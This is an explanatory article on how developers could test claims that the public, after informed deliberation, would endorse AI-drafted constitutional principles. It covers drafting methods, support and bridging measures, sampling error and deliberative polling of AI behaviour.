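# Checking whether the public would endorse AI-drafted principles after informed discussion

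## Principles written by models, and what it means for the public to endorse them

An AI constitution is a set of principles, written in ordinary language, that developers use to train or judge an AI system. Each principle is a single rule for the system's behavior, for example that it should admit when it does not know something. The constitution has no legal force. Developers write constitutions mainly for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have also begun to let language models draft the principles, sometimes from material supplied by the public and sometimes from an instruction alone. Some developers also claim that the public supports the result, or would support it if people had time to learn about the issue and discuss it. The second claim is harder to check because it concerns opinions that most people have not yet formed.

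### How a constitution steers a model

Developers had usually shaped a chatbot's conduct by showing people pairs of answers, asking which was better, and training the model towards the kind they chose. This takes tens of thousands of judgements, and nobody can tell from reading them what the model is learning to do. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human judgements about harmful content with about ten written principles.

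Their method has two stages. In the first, the researchers give a model a prompt that tends to produce a harmful answer. In their example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the model names an app that can do it. The researchers then tell the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it replies that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Next they tell it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the plan. They can repeat this cycle several times, drawing a principle at random each time, and they train the model further on the final versions. In the second stage, the model produces two answers to each prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers train a scoring model on these choices and use its scores as the reward in a last round of training. People still judge which answers are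 helpful, but a model's choices based on the principles replace human judgments of harmlessness.

The wording of a principle therefore matters, but it does not fully determine how a model behaves. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to build and evaluate constitutions, found that models trained in this way follow some principles well and struggle with others. Part of the difficulty is that a list of principles leaves open what to do when two of them conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared two ways of applying the same lists, counting each principle's verdict as one vote and letting a model weigh the whole list. The two procedures picked the same answer only 73% of the time. Models also differed in how they read single principles. When two models both treated a principle as relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured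 in 73% of cases, compared with about 81% within a single model. Some of this disagreement came from vague drafting, and better-worded principles raised the agreement between the two procedures to 78%. Still, a person who endorses a principle is approving words whose effect depends partly on the model that applies them. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares the model to a judge, who must apply general language to cases nobody described in advance.

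Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. Anthropic's published list of 2023 drew on the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, as Abiri (2026) recounts in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's account of its own rule set, argues that more capable models will not make choosing principles unnecessary, because intelligence does not determine which trade-offs to make between values on which people disagree. Outsiders can read, cite and dispute a written constitution, an advantage that Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) stress in *Living constitutions* over values left implicit in preference data. A written constitution also gives the public a definite text to accept or refuse.

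### How models come to draft principles

A model can draft principles from people's statements, from their preference data, or from an instruction alone. Principles can also have both human and model authors. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's current text, lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

Drafting from statements starts with people's written answers about how AI should behave. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, took such answers from an existing survey and had a language model split each into single principles. Software grouped principles with similar meanings, and the model summarised the most central members of each group. The researchers kept the summaries of the most tightly clustered groups, treating closeness of meaning as a rough stand-in for consensus. These summaries supplied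 half of a ten-principle constitution, and the other half came from reasons people had given for preferring one chatbot answer to another. The researchers acknowledge the limits of their selection scores, which apply to principles "that stakeholders have never actually seen". They add that their method has no ratification step and that developers should check the result with the people concerned.

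Preference data contain less: only which of two answers a person chose. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat drafting from such data as a compression problem. They look for the constitution c, of at most n principles, that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)),

where p_o stands for the choices people originally made, p_M(c) for the choices model M makes when it follows c, and agreement is the percentage of choices that match. A model first proposes principles that might explain each choice. The procedure then clusters the proposals, keeps one from each cluster, tests how well each survivor predicts the choices, and discards those that do not help.

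Findeis and colleagues call the result of inferring principles from people's choices "lossy" and non-unique, and an example from Bell and colleagues shows why. A user writes that he has "a flurk in my glooben", and two answers politely ask what he means. The person judging them preferred the longer one. A model might infer a principle in favour of detail, but the judge's stated reason was that the shorter answer sounded dismissive. A good fit to the data is also no evidence that anyone would approve of the principles. When Findeis and colleagues reversed every human choice in a dataset, their method still found principles, and a model following them matched 61% of the reversed choices in fresh data, against 34% for a model without them.

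When a model drafts principles from an instruction alone, the public contributes nothing to the draft. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had models from six families stage constitutional assemblies, in which one model played an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and several other characters. Forty sessions produced 40 constitutions with a total of 627 clauses. The constitutions shared a core, but each model family had its own emphasis. One family devoted half its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, while another devoted 12%. These constitutions were for an imagined community of AI agents, so they are weak evidence of which rules a model would write for a chatbot. They suggest, however, that the choice of drafting model can skew a text before any person has seen it. In other work, the drafting is hardly visible. The scoring model in *Inference-Time Scaling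 for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) generates principles as part of scoring an answer.

People could endorse a text from any of these sources. A principle drafted from an instruction alone might win wide and well-informed support, even if one drafted from thousands of public statements does not because of how those statements were summarised. The source of a text affects what it can be checked against, but people still need to be asked about the text itself.

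### Opinions, raw and considered

Raw opinion is the answer people give to a question they haven't prepared for. For example, an interviewer stops a shopper and asks whether the town should close the high street to traffic. She says no, which may be a sensible answer.

A considered opinion is the answer a person gives after receiving balanced information and discussing the question with people who hold different views. Suppose the same shopper spends a Saturday studying the traffic figures and discussing the closure with a café owner who wants it and a neighbour who cannot walk far. Her answer that evening is her considered opinion, even if it is still no. It counts as considered because of how she reached it, whether or not she is right.

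Endorsing a principle here means agreeing with its content and what it requires, and still agreeing when it is reworded or time has passed. A tenant who endorses the house rule "quiet after ten" also agrees when the landlord words it as "no music after ten, birthdays included", and he still agrees a month later when he is planning a party. If he stops agreeing when he hears the second wording, he was probably responding to the first wording more than to the rule.

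A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. For example, a man asked whether the council should switch bookkeeping standards may say yes to be polite, though he has heard of neither standard. In the survey results, his answer counts the same as an accountant's. Questions about how a chatbot should behave seem likely to attract many non-attitudes, because plenty of people have never had a reason to think about them.

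### Why an ordinary poll cannot settle the claim

"The public would endorse these principles after informed discussion" is a conditional claim about what people would think in circumstances that most of them will never be in. Political philosophers have long used standards of this kind. Beltoft and colleagues take theirs from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. That requires far more than a majority, and no survey could establish it. A poll cannot establish even the weaker claim that most people would say yes once they had heard the arguments.

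A poll measures raw opinion, and polling more people measures it more precisely without showing what they would think after informed discussion. In two hypothetical towns, 70% of residents tell a pollster that they support a principle. After a weekend of briefing and debate, support rises to 85% in the first town because the doubters had misread the principle, and falls to 45% in the second because the supporters had not noticed what they would lose under it. Both polls were accurate, but nobody could have predicted this difference from them. Asking respondents whether they would still agree if they knew more doesn't help, because they haven't had the discussion and so cannot report its outcome.

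Researchers can hold an informed discussion with a sample of people and treat their answers as an estimate of what everyone else would say, much as a drug trial estimates a medicine's effect on patients who never took part. The estimate is reliable only if the sample resembles the public and the discussion informed people without steering them. The sample may also reject a principle for reasons that more information would not change. Beltoft and colleagues want constitutions to mark a provision as contested when disagreement persists after informed deliberation and reflects values rather than missing facts. Even if the sample endorses a principle, people outside it have not consented to it.

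### What a yes can mean

An invented principle will serve as the running example:

"When asked about a contested political question, the assistant sets out the main positions fairly and recommends none."

The invented principle resembles real ones. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on one such principle, which researchers had reworded by hand from public statements. It favours answers "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". Most people would probably say yes to the invented principle on first reading, but that yes could mean at least four things.

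- I like how this reads. "Fairly" is an attractive word, and it is hard to be against it. This yes might not survive a clumsier sentence with the same content.
- I have no objection. The person sees nothing wrong and has not looked very hard. Many non-attitudes end up here.
- I accept what it requires. The person has understood that a voter who asks the assistant how to vote in a referendum will get no recommendation. She has also seen that the assistant will give a fair account of positions she finds repugnant, and that somebody has to decide which questions count as contested. She says yes anyway.
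- I prefer it to the alternatives. The person has compared it with other rules, perhaps one under which the assistant declines political questions altogether, or one that lets it give an opinion and label it as such.

To endorse a principle, people must accept what it demands of the assistant and of them, but they can accept it and still prefer another. Bell and colleagues measured both agreement and preference when they compared their own constitution with one drafted from preference data alone. Fifty people rated single principles from both on a five-point scale. Average agreement was between about 4.4 and 4.6 for each constitution, whether people judged for themselves or for the US population, and the differences were not statistically significant. But when another 51 people saw the two constitutions side by side, 41 preferred the researchers' own for personal use.

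A developer with the rejected constitution could thus have truthfully reported that people agreed strongly with its principles. But participants noticed that it dealt largely with style and had little on ethics or safety, and rating principles one at a time cannot show what is missing. The size of the gap should not be taken as typical, because the samples were small and judging a single principle differs from judging a whole constitution.

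These differences in meaning largely determine the order in which a check has to proceed. The developer first states whose endorsement it is claiming, how much of it, and for which text. Organisers then inform a sample of that public and let it deliberate. They compare the draft with what the participants said, and put the finished text to a vote among people who did not help produce it. A majority may still have voted for the text because of its phrasing, so researchers next test the result, for instance by rewording the principles and asking again. Finally, people see what an assistant following the principle would do, for example when asked about a referendum in their own town, and can judge whether that is what they meant to agree to.

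## Stating the claim: which population, which text, how much support

A developer who wants to test a claim of public support has six things to settle before fieldwork begins: the population, the exact text, the information and discussion that participants receive, the alternative they compare the text with, the measure of support, and the threshold for success. Each choice can move the result. A developer who leaves one of them open until the answers are in can pick whatever setting looks best, often without meaning to mislead anyone. For the principle on contested political questions, a complete claim might read as follows (an invented example):

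"After a day of balanced briefing and moderated discussion, at least 70% of adults living in Canada would accept this exact wording, as would at least 60% in each of five regions named in advance. Most would also choose it over a rule that the assistant must decline political questions."

### Text, information and alternative

The claim has to quote the text word for word, because support for one wording does not carry over to another. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) give the example of Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty. It failed by barely a percentage point, and the question left real doubt about what a yes would have authorised. Canada's Clarity Act now lets the House of Commons judge whether such a question is clear enough before the vote. The same problem arises when someone edits an AI system's constitution after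 the vote. Huang and colleagues merged and reworded participants' statements after the voting, so the votes measure support for the original statements, not the final principles.

It should also be clear whether the claim concerns each clause or the text as a whole. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, had members of the US public help develop guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines, and wars. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%, and a single figure for the whole text would not show that range.

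If the developer does not specify the briefing and discussion, a paragraph of explanation can pass as "informed deliberation". The timing of the question also matters. In some sessions, Konya and colleagues asked people whether they supported a policy both before and after they rated its clauses one by one, and support was higher the second time in every case. Perhaps the participants understood the text better by then, or perhaps agreeing to individual clauses had made it easier to agree to the whole policy. Either way, a developer with both figures would be tempted to publish the later one.

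The comparison of two constitutions in the previous section showed that similar agreement scores can hide a clear preference. A developer can also make its principles look better by comparing them with a weak alternative, such as having no rule at all. Comparing them with the assistant's current rule, or with the strongest rival that critics have proposed, is a fairer test.

### Who counts as the public

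"The public" can mean the residents of a country, the people who use the assistant, or everyone affected by its answers. Residents of a country are the easiest to sample, but if the developer sells the assistant worldwide, the sample excludes most of the people who live with the rules. Users know the product best, but a survey of them misses people who stayed away because they disliked how the assistant behaved. If a rule needs the agreement of those who live under it, the most fitting population is everyone affected. For the political principle, that includes candidates whose positions the assistant describes and citizens who never use a chatbot but share a government with voters who do. However, no list of these people exists from which to draw a random sample. A developer that doesn't specify the population can survey its own users and report their answer as the public's.

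The people who answer may be a narrower group than the claim suggests. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, because the recruitment company's tools did not allow it. They also screened out people who had neither read news about generative AI nor talked about it with family and friends, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In a survey they cite, only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public. Strictly, the result describes US adults who already knew something about the technology. The researchers do not claim that their participants represent the will of the US public as a whole.

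Online panels usually use quotas, recruiting people until the sample matches the census on a few chosen traits. Konya and colleagues did this through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and then checked what the quotas had missed. Hispanic people made up 7% of their samples and 19% of the population. Non-religious people were overrepresented and Protestants underrepresented. The participants were also more excited and less concerned about the future of AI than Americans in general. This last difference is probably the most serious for a claim about rules for AI, and matching on age or gender does little to remove it. Giving Hispanic participants more weight would correct their share of the total, but not any difference between Hispanic people who take online surveys and those who never do. Organisers can at least copy a question about attitudes to AI from a good national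 survey and recruit a sample whose answers match that survey's results.

### Measuring support

Three measures are common. For a given clause, let a₁, a₂, … be the share of each group that agrees, and w₁, w₂, … be each group's share of the population.

Overall support = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Bridging support = the smallest of a₁, a₂, …

Group-aware consensus = a₁ × a₂ × …

Overall support is the figure an ordinary poll reports. Bridging support is the lowest level of support among a stated set of groups, and Konya and colleagues used it with demographic groups such as age bands and political parties. Group-aware consensus comes from *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the online platform of that name, where participants submit statements and vote on each other's. It uses opinion groups, which the software forms from people who voted alike. Most people vote on only some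 of the statements, so the software estimates the probability that a group member agrees with a statement. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, gives the estimate as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2). The estimate is 0.5 when there are no votes, and three agreements out of three give 0.8 rather than 1.

The choice of measure can determine which clause wins. In the following invented example, group A makes up 70% of the population and group B 30%.

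| Clause | Group A | Group B | Overall support | Bridging support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 50% | 78.0% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Y | 74% | 72% | 73.4% | 72% | 0.53 |

X has almost five points more overall support than Y, but Y scores higher on both of the other measures because half of group B does not agree with X. If the developer has not named a measure in advance, it can present either clause as the public's favourite.

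Between overall support and the minimum lies a continuous range of measures. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, describe it for two groups with the formula

(w₁a₁ᵖ + w₂a₂ᵖ)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the formula gives overall support. As p falls, the less supportive group counts for more, and at minus infinity only that group counts. For the clauses above, X still leads by 75.5 to 73.4 at p = 0 (where the limit of the formula applies), but Y leads by 73.4 to 72.6 at p = −1. The developer has to make a moral or political judgement about how much extra weight a reluctant group deserves, and make it before seeing which clause it favours.

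Group-aware consensus needs particular care because it is the product of the groups' agreement rates, not the percentage of people who agree. If 80% of every group agrees, the score is 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. Huang and colleagues ended up with two opinion groups and a cut-off of 0.723. If both groups agree equally, that requires 85% support in each, but with five groups the same cut-off would require 94%. Organisers don't always control the number of groups. In Blair and colleagues' implementation of the Polis method, the software sets the number, from two to five, based on the votes.

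Groups of unequal size cause another difficulty. Blair and colleagues consider 100 voters, split 70 to 30, of whom 60 approve a statement. If both groups approve at a rate of 60%, the product of the two rates is 0.36. If all 30 in the small group approve but only 30 of the 70 in the large group do, the product rises to 0.43, so "consensus" increases even though the statement has lost its majority in the larger group. Bridging support would fall from 60% to 43%.

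The result also depends on how people are divided into groups, and The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says there is no one "right way" to do this. Blair and colleagues applied the Polis method to data from the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 voters had marked every candidate they approved of. François Bayrou, a centrist with 47% approval from across the political range, came eleventh out of twelve. When the researchers deleted more than half of the votes at random, the method's ranking differed noticeably from its ranking on complete data. When they imitated the way Polis chooses which statements to show, the two rankings were negatively correlated at low response rates. Such rates are normal: in the median Polis dataset they looked at, participants had cast only 15.5% of the possible votes. They propose splitting people by whether they approve each of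 the other statements in turn and averaging a statement's score over all these splits, which avoids relying on a single grouping. A developer who keeps to fixed groups should name them beforehand, or else name the software and its settings.

How undecided people are counted is also part of the measure. If 60 people agree, 15 disagree and 25 are unsure, support is 60% among everyone and 80% among those with a view. Both figures are correct, but only the second passes a 70% threshold.

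### Sampling error and the threshold

Even a perfectly random sample differs somewhat from the population. For a share p among n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 75% support, the margin of error is about 2.7 points either way for 1,000 people and about 8.5 points for a subgroup of 100. Halving the margin requires four times as many people. The formula covers only random sampling error, not the bias that arises when a panel attracts AI enthusiasts.

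Because of these margins, a result of 71% in a sample of 1,000 does not establish that at least 70% of the population agrees. The developer needs about 73%. For a floor of 60% in a subgroup of 100, the result has to be about 70%. If the claim doesn't specify whether the result must exceed the threshold by the margin of error, a developer can count a result as a pass when it is only compatible with one. The margins are also wide for small groups. In a sample of 1,000 in which 7% are Hispanic, the margin for Hispanic participants is about ten points. Konya and colleagues avoided groups of fewer than 100 people and divided race into White, Black and other. This was statistically reasonable, but it meant that low support among Hispanic participants could not have appeared as a separate figure.

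Statistics cannot determine how much support is enough. Huang and colleagues set their threshold to match the size of the constitution that Anthropic already used, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well. This kept the two constitutions comparable for training, but it does not show that the resulting cut-off of 0.723 is enough support. The cut-off was only a little above 0.70, the median score for all the statements that participants voted on. With two groups, a score of 0.70 corresponds to roughly 84% agreement in each, so that is about how well a typical statement about chatbot behavior did. A developer who announces 80% support for a principle should therefore also report what a typical principle would have scored with the same people.

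### Why the winners need a fresh sample

Suppose that a model drafts 100 clauses, that all of them have exactly 70% support in the population, and that 60 people rate each one. Sixty is a realistic number. In the Polis discussion of Seattle's minimum wage that Blair and colleagues analysed, 339 people had each voted on a small part of the statements, which comes to about 53 votes per statement. The standard error of each rating, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60), or 5.9 points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the largest of 100 lies about 2.5 standard errors above the average. The best clause will therefore show about

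70 + 2.5 × 5.9 ≈ 85%.

If a developer kept the ten highest-rated clauses, their average support would be about 80%. The clauses are all equally good, so the extra support comes entirely from selecting those whose raters happened to favor them.

A new sample removes this effect. Each observed score is the sum of true support and a chance error. Choosing the highest scores means choosing clauses whose errors were mostly positive, so the winners' average error is above zero. Errors in a new sample are unrelated to the choice and average zero, so the best clause will fall back to about 70%. Going back to the original raters would not help much, because a large part of the error came from who they were. People whose answers helped to select or revise a text therefore cannot supply the evidence of support for it. This rule also applies when a developer tries out five wordings and keeps the most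 popular. Konya and colleagues followed it by drawing their first clauses from a dialogue with 250 to 300 people and taking the final vote among a separate 1,000. Huang and colleagues selected their statements by the participants' votes and did not hold a second vote among new people, so the selected statements' scores are probably somewhat too high.

Chance has the opposite effect on bridging support, tending to lower the measured figure. If true support is 75% in each of 20 groups of 100 people, the standard error for each group is 4.3 points, and the lowest of the 20 independent results will on average be about 1.9 standard errors below the truth, at about 67%. The developer may then conclude that one group has serious doubts when all the groups feel the same. The developer may also notice that using fewer groups gives a better figure. With the same opinions in two groups of 500, the expected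 minimum is about 74%.

The claim therefore needs to specify the groups from the start. Konya and colleagues used 19 groups of at least 100 people. These groups overlap, since each person has an age, a religion and a party, so the calculation for independent groups only roughly estimates how far the lowest observed support may fall below the true level. Larger groups reduce the problem, and 20 groups of 400 would show a minimum of about 71%. Another remedy, which requires fewer people, is to draw a second sample from the lowest group and check whether its support is low again.

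### Majority, common ground or a share for each group

A simple majority standard counts every person equally, and nobody has to decide which groups matter. Its weakness is that the same people can lose repeatedly. If support for every clause in a constitution were split the way it is for X, half of group B might have to use an assistant whose rules they had never accepted, and the developer could still report 78% support.

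Bridging standards protect against this. The Computational Democracy Project recommends the product as a counter to the "tyranny of the majority", since a single small group that unites against a statement can keep its score low. Supporters of majority rule will object to that. Konya and colleagues criticise their own minimum on the same ground, because it ignores group size and lets the group that agrees least determine the result. They offer a more general formula, a weighted average with one setting for how much a group's size counts and another for how much extra weight reluctant groups receive. They consider the right settings an open question and say the answer may depend on the situation.

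A proportional standard applies to the constitution as a whole. If a group makes up 30% of the population and its members largely agree with one another, about three in ten clauses should reflect what they want, even if others are lukewarm about those clauses. This suits a parliament or committee, where seats can go to different parties. It suits a constitution for one assistant less well, because every clause governs the answers that everyone receives. Clauses from opposed groups may also conflict, and the model would then have to choose between them.

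A public claim seems easiest to defend if it requires both overall support and a minimum level of support in each named group. Readers can understand both numbers, and a clause cannot pass by pleasing only one large group. The minimum should be low enough to protect small groups without giving each of them a veto.

A broader objection, which no such standard resolves, is that the search for common ground drops the questions that divide people. Suppose that 95% of both groups want the assistant to be polite, while 60% of group A and 40% of group B want it not to recommend a side in a referendum. A process that keeps the clauses with the most bridging support will keep the politeness clause and drop the referendum clause. People will still ask the assistant how to vote, and its answer will depend on the developer's other rules and on the model. The constitution can thus have excellent support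 while leaving the most contested decisions to the developer. Konya and colleagues list as a limitation that their process does not directly handle cases where no consensus exists but someone must decide.

The evidence so far suggests that bridging measures don't reward vague statements, even though each side can read its own view into them. Dong and colleagues prompted a language model to answer as people of various descriptions, and asked whether each statement permits or prohibits a series of concrete cases. They counted a statement as more ambiguous the more these simulated respondents disagreed. In four Polis discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, ambiguous statements did not win more bridging support than clear ones. In another dataset, where a language model had drafted common-ground statements for small groups in the UK, vaguer drafts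 drew fewer "strongly agree" answers and more lukewarm ones, while opposition hardly changed. The simulated judgements agreed only moderately with human judgements in the one area where the researchers compared them (a rank correlation of 0.48). The findings are also correlations, so they cannot show what would happen if someone made a given principle vaguer.

A developer can meet the objection about dropped questions by listing, before fieldwork, the questions the constitution has to settle, and later reporting how people divided on each, including those the final text leaves out. Where no answer has support in every group, Konya and colleagues suggest using a plain count of approval instead. The developer may also decide such a question itself, but then it cannot claim that the public endorsed that decision.

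## Informing people and letting them deliberate before they judge

Once a developer has settled on the claim, organisers need to help people turn their initial opinions into considered ones without pushing them towards a particular answer. The best-known method is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s and developed further with Robert Luskin.

### The parts of a deliberative poll

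Organisers start with a random sample of the population because an open invitation would mainly attract people who already feel strongly. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* warns that such volunteers are likely to be unrepresentative. Everyone in the sample answers a first questionnaire before seeing any material. This records their initial opinions and later lets organisers check whether the people who took part in the discussion differed from those who stayed away.

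Participants then receive a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. People on opposed sides of the issue vet it, because an organiser who likes a proposal can write a fair-sounding text that omits the best objection. For the principle on contested political questions, one reviewer might be a campaigner who fears that chatbots will sway elections. Another might think that an assistant that never recommends anything leaves the voters who most need help without it. The briefing should state each reviewer's case in terms that reviewer accepts.

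The participants discuss the briefing in small, randomly assigned groups, which keeps allies from sitting together. A moderator prevents a few confident speakers from taking up most of the time. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, so participants can ask about matters the briefing left out. Finally, each person fills in the same questionnaire again. The group does not have to reach a verdict, so anyone who remains unconvinced can say so without persuading the others.

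An extra questionnaire between the briefing and the discussion can separate their effects. In a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, participants answered questions before they received any information, after the presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session. If most of the change in opinion appears in the second questionnaire, a good leaflet may produce much of the same change as an expensive weekend of discussion.

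### What a control group adds

Opinions can change between two questionnaires for reasons unrelated to deliberation. A chatbot scandal may break that week, or the first questionnaire may prompt people to think about the topic. Organisers therefore also give both questionnaires to a control group of similar people who take no part in the event.

In an invented example, support for the political principle rises from 52% to 66% among deliberators and from 51% to 54% among controls. The change due to deliberation is

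(66 − 52) − (54 − 51) = 14 − 3 = 11 points.

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. It relies on the assumption that the deliberators would also have moved by 3 points if they had stayed at home. The estimate has a margin of error, too. With 400 deliberators and 250 controls, and a quarter of each group switching sides, the 95% margin is about 8 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19. Discussion groups widen it further, because people who spent a day in the same room tend to leave with more similar opinions. For rooms of m people whose answers have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

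n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.05, then 400 people in rooms of ten provide only as much information as about 276 people questioned separately.

The 11 points estimate how far deliberation moved people, while the 66% estimates support after deliberation, and a developer should not confuse the two. If the claim was that at least 70% would accept the principle, it has failed, however large the change. Support that starts at 80% and stays there is a good result, because participants kept their opinion after hearing the case against it.

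### Deliberative polls on how AI should behave

Meta has held several deliberative polls, called Community Forums, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the October 2023 forum. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users, while a control group of 1,108 only answered the questionnaires. An advisory committee vetted the briefing, which listed arguments for and against each proposal. Participants met in small groups by video, and software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not volunteered to talk, intervened when someone was uncivil and helped each group draft questions for experts.

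Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table shows some of Chang and colleagues' results, giving the change in average rating for deliberators and for controls. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two changes.

| Proposal | Country | In favour, before and after | Change, deliberators | Change, controls | Difference |
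|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | US | 43.7% → 34.0% | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60* |
| The same | Germany | 33.7% → 24.7% | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | Spain | 74.6% → 87.8% | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99* |
| Be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | Germany | 17.1% → 14.8% | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.19 |
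| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | Spain | 45.9% → 61.5% | +0.90 | +0.20 | +0.70* |
| Give consistent, predictable answers if the chatbot is mainly for information | Germany | 63.2% → 75.0% | +0.41 | −0.30 | +0.71* |

The German result on humanlike chatbots would have been misleading without the controls. The deliberators' rating fell significantly (p < 0.001), but the rating among people who had not deliberated fell by most of that amount too. Across 36 questions in four countries, the deliberators' change differed significantly from the controls' in 30 of 144 cases. Chance alone would produce about seven, so deliberation evidently had some effect, but the forum did not detect one in most cases. The samples may have been too small to detect smaller effects.

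The last row is also relevant to non-attitudes. In Germany, support rose by 11.8 points, the share answering "do not know" fell by 11.4 points, and opposition hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that people without a view formed one, though the totals do not show how individuals changed their answers.

One result suggests that the public might reject the political principle. After deliberation, only 33% to 41% of participants in each country agreed that a chatbot designed as an assistant should be able to respond in ways, or on topics, that some people might find offensive. A fair account of the main political positions will sometimes offend people. The participants did not consider the political principle itself and might have made an exception for it, but a developer should explain in the briefing that following it can lead to answers some people find offensive.

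The October 2024 forum took the same approach to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey deliberated, with a control group of 1,033. In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for a forum on agents with 503 participants from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were more open to those uses if the agent had to ask for approval before finalising an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they preferred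 agents to ask about their culture rather than infer it from location or language.

These findings are newer than the 2023 ones, but both summaries describe them only in words, with no before-and-after figures and no mention of a control group. A developer can learn from them which safeguards people cared about, but not how many people supported each one or whether deliberation changed their minds. The lab has announced another forum for 2026 with more companies.

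In a separate poll in October 2025, deliberators considered the proposals in Colorado's act on automated decisions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 deliberators from across the United States, with 273 controls, and 52 from Colorado, with 67 controls. With 52 people, the margin of error on an even split is almost 14 points, which is too wide to support most claims about a single state. Colorado has since repealed and replaced its AI law, as Rose (2026) mentions in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, so any support the poll found applies to the earlier version.

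### Choosing a format

Organisers can trade depth against cost and numbers. The table compares four common formats in general terms.

| Format | Size and time | Cost per person | Depth | Measuring opinion change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Usually 50 to 150 people over several weekends | Highest | Members question witnesses and write recommendations | Difficult if the only output is a joint report |
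| Deliberative poll in person | A few hundred people for a weekend | High, because of travel and venue | Briefing, small groups and experts | Two questionnaires and a control group |
| Moderated video groups | Hundreds of people or more for a weekend or less | Moderate | Similar programme, with less informal contact | As for a poll in person |
| Text-only exchange | Hundreds or thousands of people for about an hour | Lowest | Short statements and votes on them | Possible, but organisers often compare only before and after |

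Text-only exchanges can shift opinions, but it is harder to say why. Konya and colleagues asked participants before and after their online dialogues whether the public has useful insights for guiding AI assistants on difficult questions. The share saying yes rose every time. What participants read may have changed their minds, or they may have thought better of the public because they had just been asked for their own opinion.

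Meetings and text can also be combined. vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation process, held a workshop on AI regulation in December 2024 that drew on an earlier Polis survey. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) compares votes before and after the workshop. The average vote on one statement went from slightly negative to clearly positive (−0.17 to 0.69). On whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, only 30% changed their vote. Such results show where discussion might matter, but a before-and-after comparison alone is not enough to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of voting twice.

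Moderated video groups seem the best compromise for testing whether the public would endorse a finished set of principles. They can include enough people to measure support by region or party, and adding a control group requires little more than two extra surveys. A citizens' assembly is better suited to writing principles or working out why people reject one. Replacing the participants with language models would be cheaper still, but in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), models given real respondents' records failed to reproduce the South Korean panel's opinions or how those opinions changed.

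### Checking that people learned something and heard the other side

Satisfaction scores are a poor test of learning. Participants in the 2023 forum rated the small groups above 8 out of 10, but they could have enjoyed the discussions without learning much. Knowledge questions are a better test, and Chang and colleagues asked five before and after the event. The share who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to state false things as fact) rose from 39.5% to 60.0% in Germany and from 34.0% to 49.6% in the United States. Brazilians gained less, and their score on the question of how chatbots work fell slightly.

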